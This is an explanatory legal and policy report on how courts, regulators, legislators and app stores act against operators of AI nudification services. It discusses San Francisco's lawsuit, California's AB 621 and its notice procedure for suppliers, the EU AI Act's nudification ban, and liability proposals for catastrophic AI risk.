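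In a recent copyright case, Aylo, which owns Pornhub, sued Anatoly Chernov for showing its videos on a pirate site. Chernov lived outside the United States and had no valid physical address, so the court allowed Aylo to serve him by email, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2026). He never replied. Judge Benjamin Settle weighed seven factors in considering a default judgment, including the merits of the claim, the sum at stake and whether Chernov had an excuse for his silence. Only the general preference for deciding cases on full argument counted against the judgment.

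Aylo asked for $15,000 for each of 5,635 videos, or about $84.5 million. Settle awarded the legal minimum of $750 each, or about $4.2 million, because Aylo had no concrete evidence of what it had lost or what Chernov had gained. He accepted that Aylo might never collect, and treated this as a reason to grant an injunction as well. The remedy most likely to affect Chernov was Settle's order that domain registrars and registries transfer his domain names to Aylo. Settle called copyright law ambiguous on whether a court can give such an order to companies that are not part of the case, but noted that Chernov had not appeared to object.

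Such orders need careful drafting. TorrentFreak's *Court Orders Porkbun and Other Registrars to Hand Over PornXP Domains* describes a similar Aylo case, in which the registrar Porkbun refused to hand over a dozen domains because the order mentioned only registries, which manage whole endings such as .com, and not registrars, which sell individual names. Aylo had to go back to court for an amended order. Operators can also switch to new domains. When Amazon sued a group of absent DVD pirates, they closed some domains and opened others during the case. The court awarded Amazon about $6 million, but TorrentFreak's *Amazon Wins $6 Million in Damages Against Pirated DVD Stores* calls the injunction "the real prize". The court let Amazon ask to extend the injunction to any further sites that it could link to the same people.

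This method should work about as well against nudification websites, but not against someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

### What survives when the defendant has no money

Civil suits can compensate victims, deter other wrongdoers, and lead a court to declare publicly that the defendant wronged the plaintiff. Compensation depends almost entirely on the defendant's assets. If the defendant is judgment-proof, an award of $4 million is worth nothing on the day the court makes it. It may be worth something later, because a money judgment in California lasts ten years and the plaintiff can renew it, so an operator who later buys a house in Los Angeles could lose it.

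Deterrence depends less on assets, because an operator without a bank account in the country still suffers if he loses a domain name that customers know. A plaintiff who expects the defendant to move money abroad can also ask a court to freeze it before the defendant learns of the case, though a freeze only works on money the court can find and reach. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, requested such a freeze in a 2026 case over online subscriptions, and a federal court granted the request in modified form on 4 June.

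A court's finding can vindicate a plaintiff even if the defendant has no money, and that may matter a good deal to someone whose classmates or employer have seen a fake nude of her. But a default judgment vindicates her less than a trial would, because the judge has heard only one side. It also gives later courts little guidance. When San Francisco sued the operators of nudification sites, Emily Slifer of the child protection group Thorn told Fortune (2024) that the case could set a legal precedent. It is more likely to do so if a defendant appears in court and contests it.

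### San Francisco's suit

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography. People visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). Chiu sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a city attorney sue over unlawful business practices and seek up to $2,500 for each violation. The complaint did not ask for damages for the women and girls in the images, so it could not have compensated them even if every defendant had been able to pay.

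The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* identifies five site owners only as "Doe" and a number because Chiu did not yet know who they were. Seven months later his office had found names for them, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) lists ten defendants and 22 sites. But a defendant's name does not always reveal who is behind a site. Two of the defendants, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs, are Estonian companies that share two addresses in Tallinn. They may have the same owner, or they may just use the same company-registration agent.

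Chiu described the state of the case to Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. He had served eight defendants, and the outcomes so far depended heavily on where each one was based:

| Defendant | Location | Sites named | Sites apparently inaccessible by March 2025 | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briver | New Mexico | 2 | 1 | Settled |
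| Richard Tang | Illinois | 1 | 1 | Settled |
| Itai Tech | England | 5 | 0 | Default judgment expected |
| Defirex | Estonia | 1 | 0 | Default judgment expected |
| CodeBionic Labs | Estonia | 1 | 1 | Default judgment expected |
| Gaofan Xu | China | 2 | 2 | Not yet served |

Both defendants who settled were in the United States, where a California judgment is fairly easy to enforce. But the owner's location does not explain which sites closed. Both of Xu's sites had gone offline a year before Chiu's update, although Chiu had still not managed to serve him. All five of Itai Tech's sites apparently remained online.

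Of the 22 sites, 15 seemed to be inaccessible by March 2025, before the court had entered judgment against anyone. Some registrars and registries had helped voluntarily, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some operators may have closed their own sites to avoid attention. Most of the visible effect therefore came from the investigation and the filing of the suit.

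Progress then slowed. Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, told NBC Bay Area in the first half of 2025 that 11 of the targeted sites had shut, and Chiu gave the same number in February 2026, apparently counting only the original 16 sites. He added "at least in California", so some sites may only have blocked visitors from the state. At least one service, ClothOff, carried on. The March 2025 complaint listed its main site among those that had gone offline, but in October 2025 ClothOff was answering press questions about its safeguards, and a teenager in New Jersey was suing to have it taken down.

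Briver's settlement includes a civil penalty of $100,000, which is the maximum for 40 violations. Its two sites received about 5.5 million visits in the first half of 2024, so the penalty looks small even though not every visit produced an image. The permanent injunction probably matters more, because it bars the company and its owners from running any such site again. If they did, a judge could hold them in contempt of court, which can mean fines or jail.

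*San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*, a summary on Particle.news, reports that Tang at first refused to stop, arguing that his tool was protected speech and that he was immune under Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that legal experts had warned the case might bring wider First Amendment challenges. Tang's settlement and the expected defaults make it less likely that a court will rule on those arguments in this case, which helps Chiu but leaves the next city attorney to face the same arguments.

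Default judgments could still get sites taken offline. In August 2024 Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune that Chiu faced an "uphill battle" but might get sites taken down because their owners ignored the case. Chiu has asked for an order that would bind registrars, registries, web hosts, payment processors and sign-in providers once they receive notice of it. Many of the sites let users sign in with a Google account, so they depended on well-known American companies for sign-in as well as for their web addresses.

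### Itai Tech in two countries

Itai Tech, the company with five sites in Chiu's complaint, had its registered office in Norwich, so Ofcom could act against it within the UK. Ofcom opened a case about one of the sites, Undress.cc, on 9 May 2025. The company blocked British visitors soon afterwards, but it ignored a formal request for information in June and answered only after Ofcom's provisional decision in September. In November Ofcom (2025) fined it £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for ignoring the request. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the company paid both fines and that Ofcom closed the case in January 2026. The £55,000 was about two-fifths of all the money Ofcom had collected under the Online Safety Act by October 2026.

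Itai Tech's fine was low for a failure to check ages. The law firm Slaughter and May compares it with Ofcom's fines of £1 million and £800,000 against two other pornography providers, and attributes the difference partly to the early block on British visitors. Paying may also have helped the company leave the UK company register. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reports that it had recently applied for removal. Creditors can object to such an application, so an unpaid debt to Ofcom might have delayed it.

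Meanwhile, the same company was heading for a default judgment in San Francisco, but it had less to fear from that case. English courts also follow the rule against enforcing foreign penalties that helps 4chan against Ofcom, and they usually refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against a company that was not present in the other country and did not take part in the case.

Ofcom obtained money, information and a block in one country, but Chiu may obtain an order that removes the sites everywhere. American companies run the registries for addresses ending in .cc and .app, so a California judgment could make Undress.cc and Undress.app inaccessible to British users too. If the company dissolves first, its owners could try to move the domains to a new company, and Chiu would have to show that the same people controlled it.

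The women in the images received no money from either case. Ofcom's fine did not concern them, because the duty that Itai Tech broke is meant to keep children from seeing pornography. The company could have complied by checking its customers' ages, while still undressing women in images for adults.

### Suits by victims and by Meta

A victim who sues for herself can ask for compensation, but she has to do much of the work that Chiu's staff did. In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff. She says a classmate had used the service two years earlier to turn a beach photograph from her Instagram account into a fake nude. She has the advantage of knowing which service made the image, since most victims cannot trace an image to its source.

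She had already tried suing over the use of the site. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that people in such cases invoke their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves because the claims rely partly on child pornography law. This made it "extremely difficult" to learn what had happened. The second suit names a company in the British Virgin Islands and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus. It is hard to serve papers in those places, and it would be even harder to collect money there.

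Chiu's complaint had attributed ClothOff's main site to somebody else, a Florida corporation with an address in a Los Angeles apartment, but only "on information and belief". Both attributions could be right if the service changed hands or used several companies. If one is wrong, a judgment against the company it names might not affect the real owner.

The New Jersey plaintiff wants the site removed from the internet and its content deleted, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5. A default judgment could help get the site removed, as it might in San Francisco, but it would do less to reveal how the business works. The complaint alleges that other nudification services run on ClothOff's software, and Indicator pointed out that the exchange of evidence before trial might confirm this. Defendants who never appear don't hand over documents, so her lawyers would have to seek the evidence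 from ClothOff's suppliers.

Some victims sue companies and individuals together, as three Arizona women did in January 2026 after their Instagram posts were used to make AI pornography, according to Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026). A man with a job and a house may be easier to collect from than a foreign website, and a large company that comes to court is the easiest to collect from. Women are suing xAI, which can pay if they win, over sexual images of them that Grok generated. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas.

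In June 2025 Meta announced a suit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the maker of the CrushAI nudification apps, to stop it from advertising them on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly got around its advertising review after Meta removed earlier adverts. Because Meta sued where the company was incorporated, it avoided much of the difficulty of serving a foreign defendant and enforcing a judgment abroad. It sued over breaches of its own advertising terms, so it also did not have to find a victim or prove where an image came from.

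Meta's suit was narrower than Chiu's. An order to stop advertising on Meta's platforms can deprive CrushAI of customers, but it leaves the apps running and gives the women in the images nothing. Meta also had an interest in presenting itself as the injured party, because it had sold the adverts. But few victims could afford to sue in Hong Kong, so a large company's self-interest may be one of the more practical ways to get a small foreign operator into court.

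### Liability for catastrophes

Even a rich AI developer would be judgment-proof after a large enough disaster. If its system helped someone cause a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage, a company worth $10 billion could pay for 1% of it. After a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, there might be no plaintiffs and no courts.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way around the problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that a company can afford to pay for, when those accidents reveal that it was also risking something much worse. The award would reflect that risk as well as the harm done. Weil would not require proof of malice or recklessness, which American courts normally demand for punitive damages.

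Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected liability is $1 million a year. Everyone else bears the other $99 million of expected harm. Now suppose the same practices also have a 10% chance each year of causing a minor accident with $5 million of damage. Punitive damages of $990 million for each minor accident would restore the missing incentive, because 10% of $990 million is $99 million.

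That $990 million award would be 198 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people not in the case. Weil's damages would concern harm that has not yet happened, mostly to people not in the case, so courts might well strike them down unless legislators found another legal basis. The calculation also depends on an estimate of the chance of an unprecedented disaster. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the right award would fall from $990 million to $9.9 million.

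Weil also favours compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky systems, and refuse to cover the worst. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are sceptical because, they argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), cyber insurance has done little to make policyholders more secure. Insurers have even less data on AI catastrophes than on hacking, and they cannot cover unlimited losses. American nuclear operators have to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after an accident, but the total is roughly $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at about that level.

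These disagreements are about companies that take part in the system. An operator willing to ignore a safety rule can also ignore an insurance rule, and punitive damages do not further deter someone who could not pay ordinary damages. Compulsory insurance works for nuclear power partly because nobody can run a reactor in secret or without a licence. Cars are a closer comparison for small AI services. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance, but the Insurance Research Council estimates that about one driver in seven is uninsured.

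This gap matters less if the greatest danger comes from the most advanced models, since the companies that train them tend to have large assets and investors to answer to. It matters more if someone with no assets can download a capable open-weight model, remove its safeguards and cause a disaster. Legislators could make the original developer liable for modifications it should have foreseen, so that a solvent company would have to pay. This would give developers a reason to test, before release, how easily others can remove a model's safeguards. It would also give them a reason not to release the model at all, which would hurt the many people who use open-weight models lawfully.

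In Britain, someone injured by an uninsured driver can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund through a levy. A similar fund for AI could compensate victims of an operator who hides or has no money. Law-abiding companies and their customers would pay for it, and the operator would have no more reason to be careful than before.

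## Making the operator's suppliers liable

San Francisco sued the people who ran the nudification sites but none of the companies that kept them online. Some registrars helped anyway, but one that refused would have faced little legal risk. The city attorney, David Chiu, wrote to California legislators that this gap allowed "enablers of bad actors to profit off deepfake pornography with impunity". *Deepfake pornography* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 621, includes his letter. Chiu sponsored the bill while the lawsuit was under way, and it became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A company that keeps supplying a nudification service after receiving evidence of what the service does may now have to pay damages or penalties itself.

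### When gatekeeper liability makes sense

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave this approach its name. Gatekeeper liability, as he defined it, falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He was mainly interested in white-collar offences, where a fraudster may need an accountant's signature or a lawyer's opinion. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions for using it:

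1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. The gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to stop it.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who have to put up with more suspicion.

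Nudification services are a fairly good candidate for supplier liability. The harm is serious, and an operator in a distant country can ignore most penalties. Suppliers do not always have enough incentive of their own to refuse these customers. A CBS News investigation in June 2025, which the Senate committee cites, found hundreds of adverts for "nudify" apps on Meta's platforms. Suppliers can easily detect a customer that calls itself Undress.cc, and more easily still when a victim reports it. The weak point is that dropping an operator may not reliably stop it, because it can look for another host in another country.

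Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers that act as "bouncers", turning away people who fail a simple test, from those that act as "chaperones", which have a continuing relationship with a client and watch what the client does. A registrar that cancels a nudification site's domain is a bouncer. A cloud provider that inspected each customer's use of its rented computers for nudification would be a chaperone. Such inspection would cost far more than cancelling a domain and would intrude on every other customer.

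Supplier liability can't work if the wrongdoer doesn't need a supplier. Zittrain argues that the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, a file-sharing company, had no practical effect on the distribution of file-sharing software, partly because newer programs worked without a central company. Someone who runs an open-weight image model at home is in much the same position as the users of those programs. Zittrain expected regulators who ran out of intermediaries to turn to software developers, and proposals to make AI developers liable for foreseeable modifications of their models follow that pattern.

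### The supplier's calculation

A purely self-interested supplier will drop a customer when

M < p × F

M is the profit that the supplier makes from the customer, and p and F are again the chance of enforcement and the penalty. A bigger fine can deter a large supplier, which is able to pay any likely penalty, but not a judgment-proof operator. Complying may also require an operator to close its whole business, while the supplier gives up one customer among thousands.

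Suppose a nudification app earns $100,000 a year through an app store that takes a 30% commission, and that the store's $30,000 is all profit. AB 621 lets a public prosecutor seek $25,000 for each violation. If a court found only one violation, the store would make more money by keeping the app even if enforcement were certain. With ten violations the penalty would be $250,000, and the store should drop the app if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 12%.

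Suppliers with smaller margins should drop the app sooner. The table adds a payment company that keeps 3% of the app's revenue and a web host that makes $500 a year from it. The percentages show how likely enforcement must be before each supplier should drop the app.

| Supplier | Yearly profit from the app | 1 violation | 10 violations | 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | $30,000 | Keeps the app | 12% | 1.2% |
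| Payment company | $3,000 | 12% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Web host | $500 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The number of violations matters a great deal, but AB 621 does not define "violation." A court might count each fake image, each woman depicted, or only each service that the supplier failed to drop. If it counted images, a busy app could produce thousands of violations in a week.

Reputation usually pushes suppliers in the same direction. A company the size of Apple would hardly notice $30,000 a year, but it would worry about a news story involving a schoolgirl and an app in its store. A supplier with no reputation to protect and no assets within legal reach, however, is about as hard to deter as the operator it serves.

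### Why knowledge is not enough in general American law

Before AB 621, p was close to zero for most suppliers. American law holds people liable for helping wrongdoers, but the Supreme Court has interpreted that liability narrowly for companies that offer the same service to everyone.

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, arguing that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that a company aids and abets an attack only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it. These companies had treated ISIS much as they treated other users. The family had also identified no legal duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service illegally.

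Copyright owners fared no better against an internet provider that had received far more specific warnings. Over about two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox Communications 163,148 notices of piracy on its customers' connections. Sony pointed out that in that period Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the piracy it identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

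On 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Under the majority's rule, a service provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seems to have rejected a knowledge-based test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

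Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule far too generous to providers. Under it, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without being liable even if the customer says he needs it because another company cut him off for piracy. She would also have allowed liability for aiding and abetting, which requires an intention to help the wrongdoer. She thought Cox lacked that intention, partly because the notices identified only a connection, which a household or a university might share.

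A web host with a nudification service as a customer has a weaker excuse than Cox. It knows who the customer is, and the customer's main business is what the victim complains of. But the host would probably still win under a rule like the one in *Cox*, because web hosting has many lawful uses and the host never encouraged anyone to make fake nude images of a classmate.

Both decisions interpret federal law, and neither prevents a state from creating its own duty. The majority in *Cox* remarked that legislators who want to impose this kind of liability usually do so expressly. California has now done that for one kind of customer.

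### What AB 621 requires of suppliers

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) makes it unlawful to knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid or abet, the creation and disclosure of sexual deepfakes without consent. Proving what a company knew is difficult, so the statute gives victims and prosecutors a procedure for establishing it:

1. The person depicted, or a public prosecutor such as a city attorney, sends the supplier evidence that it is serving a "deepfake pornography service" that breaks the law. If the supplier's website prominently displays a customer service email address or another reporting channel, the evidence has to go there.
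2. The message must name the service, describe in general terms what the supplier provides to it, and give the sender's contact details. The supplier may use those details only to ask for further information that it needs in order to act.
3. The supplier has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop providing its services. A court can extend the period if the police need more time for an investigation, presumably because shutting a site down can alert its owner.
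4. If the supplier has not taken those steps when the time runs out, the court presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the abuse.

The supplier can still rebut the presumption. It might show that the site was never its customer, or that the site mainly does something else. But it now has to produce evidence, and it can no longer win just because the victim has no access to its internal emails. A plaintiff can also sue without sending any notice, but then she has to prove knowledge or recklessness in the ordinary way. (AB 621 contains a separate presumption, about consent, against the operators themselves.)

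A victim who wins can recover the defendant's gains, punitive damages, lawyers' fees, and either her actual losses or between $1,500 and $50,000 for each work. A public prosecutor can seek the $25,000 penalties and an injunction without proving that anyone was actually harmed, and the sums rise if the defendant acted with malice. The $25,000 is ten times the maximum Chiu could seek per violation in his lawsuit, so Briver's $100,000 settlement would cover only four violations at the new rate.

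The procedure is useful even if nobody goes to court. A host that receives a proper notice can no longer assume that the chance of enforcement is negligible, because the sender has a dated record of what the host knew. San Francisco has since written to Apple and Google about nudification apps in their stores. A victim could do much the same by email, without finding the operator, serving papers in Minsk or working out which shell company owns the site.

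### Services and suppliers outside the rule

AB 621's presumption covers suppliers only if the customer is a service whose "primary purpose" is creating digitally produced sexual images. That leaves out a general chatbot or photo editor, even one that many people use to make nude images of strangers. A notice about Grok would therefore pose little risk to xAI's cloud suppliers. An operator might also try to escape the definition by adding a face-swapping tool or a virtual dressing room, though a court could look at what customers do with the site.

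The definition covers services that create images, so a gallery that only publishes fakes made elsewhere would probably also fall outside it. A victim could still sue the gallery's host for facilitating the abuse, but could not rely on the presumption.

Legislators also exempted internet access providers from liability for merely carrying traffic. A broadband company in Los Angeles does not have to block Undress.cc, and California's net neutrality law, which the exemption refers to, generally bars it from blocking lawful websites. AB 621 can therefore take away a site's host or payment account, but it does not require access providers to block a site that finds suppliers elsewhere.

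The least certain limit is Section 230, the federal law that Richard Tang invoked in San Francisco. It generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. AB 621 exempts conduct that Section 230 protects, though federal law would have protected that conduct anyway.

Section 230 may protect suppliers better than operators. A nudification service produces the fake image with its own software, so the operator can't easily argue that someone else provided it. The entire site, however, is someone else's content to the web host. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a web host and a payment company were immune from state-law claims over stolen photographs on their customers' sites.

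Prosecutors can answer with a later decision from the same court, *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), which let a city forbid rental platforms from processing bookings for unlicensed homes. The court reasoned that the rule concerned the transaction and did not require the platforms to monitor or remove any listing. Prosecutors could make the same argument about a company that processes payments for a nudification app. The argument is weaker against a web host, which can hardly stop serving a site without removing its content. An app store falls somewhere in between because it both displays apps and takes a share of the money.

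Judges may be turning against broad readings of the immunity. The same appeals court applied Section 230 to bar a claim in another case, but all three judges on the panel wrote or joined separate opinions complaining that precedent had stretched it too far. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court agrees with them, some suppliers that ignore an AB 621 notice will have a credible defence. Many may still prefer to drop the customer, because winning on Section 230 could easily cost more in legal fees than a small nudification site is worth to them.

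### Importers and representatives in the EU

The EU's AI Act also puts pressure on companies around a foreign AI provider, but it uses a method from product safety law. European regulators cannot easily inspect a toy factory in another continent, so they impose duties on the European business that brings the toys in. The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Act likewise covers importers, distributors and deployers as well as providers. Its main duties for them concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants:

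| Role | Who it is | Main duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative | A person or company in the EU that a foreign provider appoints | Keep the provider's documents, answer regulators, and resign if the provider breaks the Act |
| Importer | The EU business that first brings a foreign company's system to the EU market | Check that the provider has tested and documented the system and appointed a representative |
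| Distributor | A business that sells the system on | Check the safety marking and paperwork, and stop selling if something seems wrong |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses the system in its work | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee it, and suspend use if it appears dangerous |

If a defiant provider refuses to appoint a representative, no importer can lawfully bring its recruitment software to the European market, and a German employer that wants to stay within the law will probably buy from someone else. The importer must check for a representative before selling, so nobody has to send a notice first. AB 621's procedure, by contrast, starts only after a service is operating and a victim or a prosecutor has noticed it.

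Most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products that already have their own EU safety rules. The duty on foreign providers of general-purpose AI models to appoint a representative has applied since August 2025, but it exempts most open-source models.

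The same amendments added a ban on nudification systems, which has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

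The EU ban is wider than AB 621 in one respect. Providers may not offer AI systems in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against creating such material, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Offering a general image generator that undresses people on request could therefore break the ban even if most customers use it for other purposes.

But the ban reaches fewer kinds of supplier. It covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, which are activities of providers, importers and business users. A domain registrar or a payment company does none of these, and whether an app store does is debatable. A foreign nudification website also has no importer, because its customers go straight to the site. Nor does the Act impose a deployer's duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. European authorities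 would have to use other laws against the site's host or its bank.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. This suggests that few of the leading operators were worried enough by the prospect of large fines to leave in advance. It is too early to tell how well regulators will enforce the ban.

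### Suppliers that remove too much

The main objection to gatekeeper liability is that suppliers will also drop customers who have done nothing wrong. CDT's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), a paper from an American digital rights group, argued that the threat of liability makes intermediaries less willing to host other people's material. Lawyers call the result collateral censorship. It happens because dropping a lawful site loses the supplier only a small fee, which is less than the penalty it risks by keeping a site that turns out to be unlawful.

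Even a small chance of a penalty can lead a supplier to drop a legitimate customer. Suppose a web host makes $300 a year in profit from a photo editor for artists who work with nude models, and receives a notice that calls the editor a nudification service. The host is 98% sure that the notice is wrong, but a 2% chance of a $25,000 penalty has an expected cost of $500, so it drops the customer without considering the editor's value to the artists. It might not even investigate, because an hour of a lawyer's time could cost more than the year's profit.

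TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed AB 621 for a related reason. It won amendments that clarified what counts as sufficient notice and limited the rule to services a company still provides. It still objected to the bill's core provision, which lets a victim or prosecutor sue any company that fails to cut off the service within 30 days of a notice. TechNet was not neutral, since its members would bear the penalties, but web hosts are generally poorly placed to judge whether a stranger consented to an image.

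Experience with copyright suggests that bad notices are common. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of more than 100 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that did not match the work in question, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. Automated systems sent most of the requests. Under AB 621, only a depicted person or a public prosecutor can trigger the presumption, so the error rate should be lower, though some people will still send bad notices by mistake or because of a grudge.

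The best reply to the objection is that AB 621 covers an unusually narrow class of customer. Shutting down a site that exists to undress people in photographs removes very little lawful speech. Defamation is much harder, because a host would have to find out whether a statement is true, and removing it by mistake could silence a whistleblower. The reply becomes weaker as legislators apply the method more widely. If they made hosts liable for chatbots that give "harmful" answers, hosts would have to make difficult judgments about lawful speech and would have the same incentive to drop the customer.

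The effect of gatekeeping also depends on how many alternative suppliers there are. A site dropped by one of a thousand web hosts can move to another within a day, which limits the harm to a lawful site dropped by mistake but also lets a nudification service stay online. Where a handful of companies control something essential, such as card payments, gatekeeping works much better and mistakes do much more harm. Safeguards against error are therefore most valuable at the suppliers that are most effective as gatekeepers.

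Legislators can start by changing the notice requirements. AB 621 requires evidence "sufficient to demonstrate" a violation, which in principle lets a host ignore a bare accusation, but the host learns whether the evidence was sufficient only when a court rules. American copyright law makes people liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes, and AB 621 has no similar provision. Adding one would deter malicious notices, but it might also scare off victims, such as a 17-year-old who is sure the picture is of her but less sure which website made it.

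Another safeguard is to have a judge decide before any supplier must act, as British courts do when Ofcom applies for a business disruption measure. This protects lawful customers better, because somebody with no money at stake examines the evidence. It is also slower and more expensive, and few victims could pay for it. Under AB 621, a court normally gets involved only if the supplier refuses to act and someone sues, so a host that drops its customer on the tenth day will probably never have to explain the decision.

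AB 621 does not provide for a counter-notice, which would cost less than a court hearing. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a customer whose material a host has removed can object in writing, and the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The customer has to give a name and address, accept the authority of an American court and agree to accept service of process. An honest photo editor would lose little by doing this, but the owner of a site like ClothOff would have to give up the anonymity that makes the site hard to sue.

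Some operators would lie about their names in a counter-notice, and an openly defiant one with no assets might sign it willingly. A restored nudification service could also produce thousands of images while the victim looked for a lawyer. If legislators add a counter-notice to laws like AB 621, they could require the supplier to verify the operator's identity first and keep the service offline until a judge holds a quick hearing.

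## App stores

A nudification website can replace its web host in a day, but an iPhone app has few other places to go. Apple and Google run the main app stores outside China, and each controls several things that a website operator would buy from different companies:

- It reviews every app and every update before publishing it.
- It gives the app a page and decides where it appears in search results and adverts.
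- It usually collects in-app payments, and keeps a commission of up to 30%.
- It grants the account that a developer needs to publish anything at all.

An operator that loses its account therefore loses its distribution, much of its income and its means of fixing faults all at once.

The store does not need a court's permission to do this. Its contract lets it remove apps that break its rules, and the First Amendment restrains governments, not Apple. 4chan's arguments against Ofcom would be of little use to a developer in this position. A legal notice typically leads to a removal in five steps:

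1. A regulator, prosecutor or victim names the app and explains which law or store rule it breaks.
2. The store's staff examine the app and decide whether they agree.
3. The store gives the developer a chance to fix the problem, or skips this step in bad cases. Apple's rules of June 2026 allow immediate removal for "egregious or repeated behavior", according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).
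4. The store withdraws the app, either in one country or everywhere.
5. It may also close the developer's account, which takes down the developer's other apps.

Removal stops new downloads and updates, but copies already on people's phones generally keep working. When Apple removed the game Fortnite in August 2020, people who had installed it could still play, but they could not get the next season. An AI app can also become outdated after removal, and it usually depends on a remote server. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) examines the privacy policies of apps that put one person's face on another's body. Of the 98 apps that disclosed how they handled facial data, 81 processed it on remote servers and only 17 on the phone. The companies hosting those servers could disable even the installed copies of the 81 apps.

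### San Francisco's letters

On 16 July 2026 Chiu sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Most were presented as face-swapping tools. One app had more than a million downloads, and its website offered image styles such as "bikini queen curvy", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*.

Besides seeking the removal of 13 apps, Chiu told the companies to stop processing payments for the developers and to check regularly for replacements, TechSpot reports. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply and warned that they could otherwise face penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

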